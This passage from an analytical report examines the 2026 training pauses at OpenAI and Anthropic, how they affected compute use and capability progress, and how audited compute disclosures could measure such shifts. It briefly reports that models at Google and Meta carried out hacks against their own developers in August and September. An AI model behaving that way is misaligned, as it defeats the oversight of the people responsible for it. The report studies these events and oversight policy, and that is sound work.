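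Capital-spending guidance from the large cloud companies is even less useful here. It covers buildings, networks and chips for many customers, and the companies plan these purchases too far ahead to react to a two-week pause at one AI developer. Anthropic must also pay most of its own multi-year commitments whatever it does with the chips.

### Why the effect is so hard to isolate

The effect on capability would be hard to see even with much better data. If OpenAI's pace fell by 5 to 11 percent, as in the first row of the earlier table, the company would be about five to ten days behind after three months. A capability index rises only when someone tests a better model, and a company can easily move a release by ten days for marketing or technical reasons.

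The companies also timed their pauses partly in response to rapid improvements in capabilities. Altman explained the August pause by saying that model progress was "now extremely rapid", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. If companies slow down when progress is fastest, a simple comparison will tend to find rapid progress around the time of a pause, and could even make it look as if pauses speed up AI.

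Other things changed at the same time. On 6 September, the day OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown, the company reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). More automated research could have offset some or all of the loss from moving compute. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how fast OpenAI would have progressed with the same agents but without moving compute.

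Researchers would normally compare OpenAI with a similar company that had not changed anything. Google and Meta are the obvious candidates, but they also reported hacks by their own models in August and September, so they had the same reasons to tighten their training. Even a company that changed nothing would be an imperfect comparison, because it might gain customers from OpenAI or have less reason to hurry after a rival slowed down.

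Nearly all the information about the shifts comes from the companies. Yicai reports that some people online suspected the August pause was marketing, or worried that other companies might use safety to excuse failed training runs. There is no evidence that either happened at OpenAI, and the Hugging Face attack gave it a real reason to stop. But outsiders could not tell a safety pause from a failed run without seeing the company's records.

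### What the year does show

The clearest effect was on services. Customers did not get GPT-6.1 Astra when they otherwise would have, and they had to wait for some of Anthropic's advanced models. Services still improved because customers received other new models, but probably by less than they would have otherwise. Both release decisions and the shift in compute caused this loss.

Installed compute apparently did not fall. OpenAI used chips for smaller training runs and monitoring, and Anthropic's contracts committed it to far more compute than it already had. Spending did not fall noticeably either, and part of it went to new safeguards. Anthropic's successful share offering suggests that months of talk about slowing down had not deterred investors. But Anthropic announced its training delay 11 days after its shares began trading, so the offering doesn't show how investors reacted to the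 delay.

Capability gains probably slowed a little at OpenAI because training lost compute, but nobody has measured by how much. Both companies also limited how much they were willing to slow down. Chen called taking OpenAI far off the frontier a "horrible strategy", and Amodei wrote in September that progress would still seem fast even after the slowdown he wanted. We therefore can't infer from the year's events what would happen under a much stricter rule, such as a 15 percent cap on capability research.

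### What verified disclosures would add

Larsen and Dean's proposal for companies to log their compute and publish totals by type of use would answer some of the questions that announcements leave open. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute pauses a training run that uses ten of them. Its public statement could be the same in each of these cases:

| | Before | Chips sit idle | Chips go to other capability research | Chips go to safety research |
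|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 50 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Safety research | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Customer inference | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Idle | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Capability progress would slow in the first and third cases but perhaps hardly at all in the second, where the company only replaces one project with another. Safety research would gain compute only in the third. Monthly totals would show which case occurred, what Chen's 5 to 10 percent refers to, and how much of it went to monitoring.

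Outsiders would need to check the totals. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could compare a company's published totals with its internal records. If the error Larsen and Dean think auditors could get down to is 6 percent of all compute, an auditor might miss a shift of five percentage points but would probably notice one of ten. Month-to-month changes could be more accurate than the totals if the company labelled similar jobs the same way each time.

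If several companies published comparable figures for a few years, researchers could estimate how much a shift slows progress. They would need to compare companies that moved compute at different times, because disclosures alone don't show what would have happened without the shift. For example, if one company cut its research compute by 20 percent and then improved 11 percent more slowly than similar companies, that would support the research elasticity of one half that Gan assumes. If it improved only 5 percent more slowly, the elasticity would be closer to a quarter.
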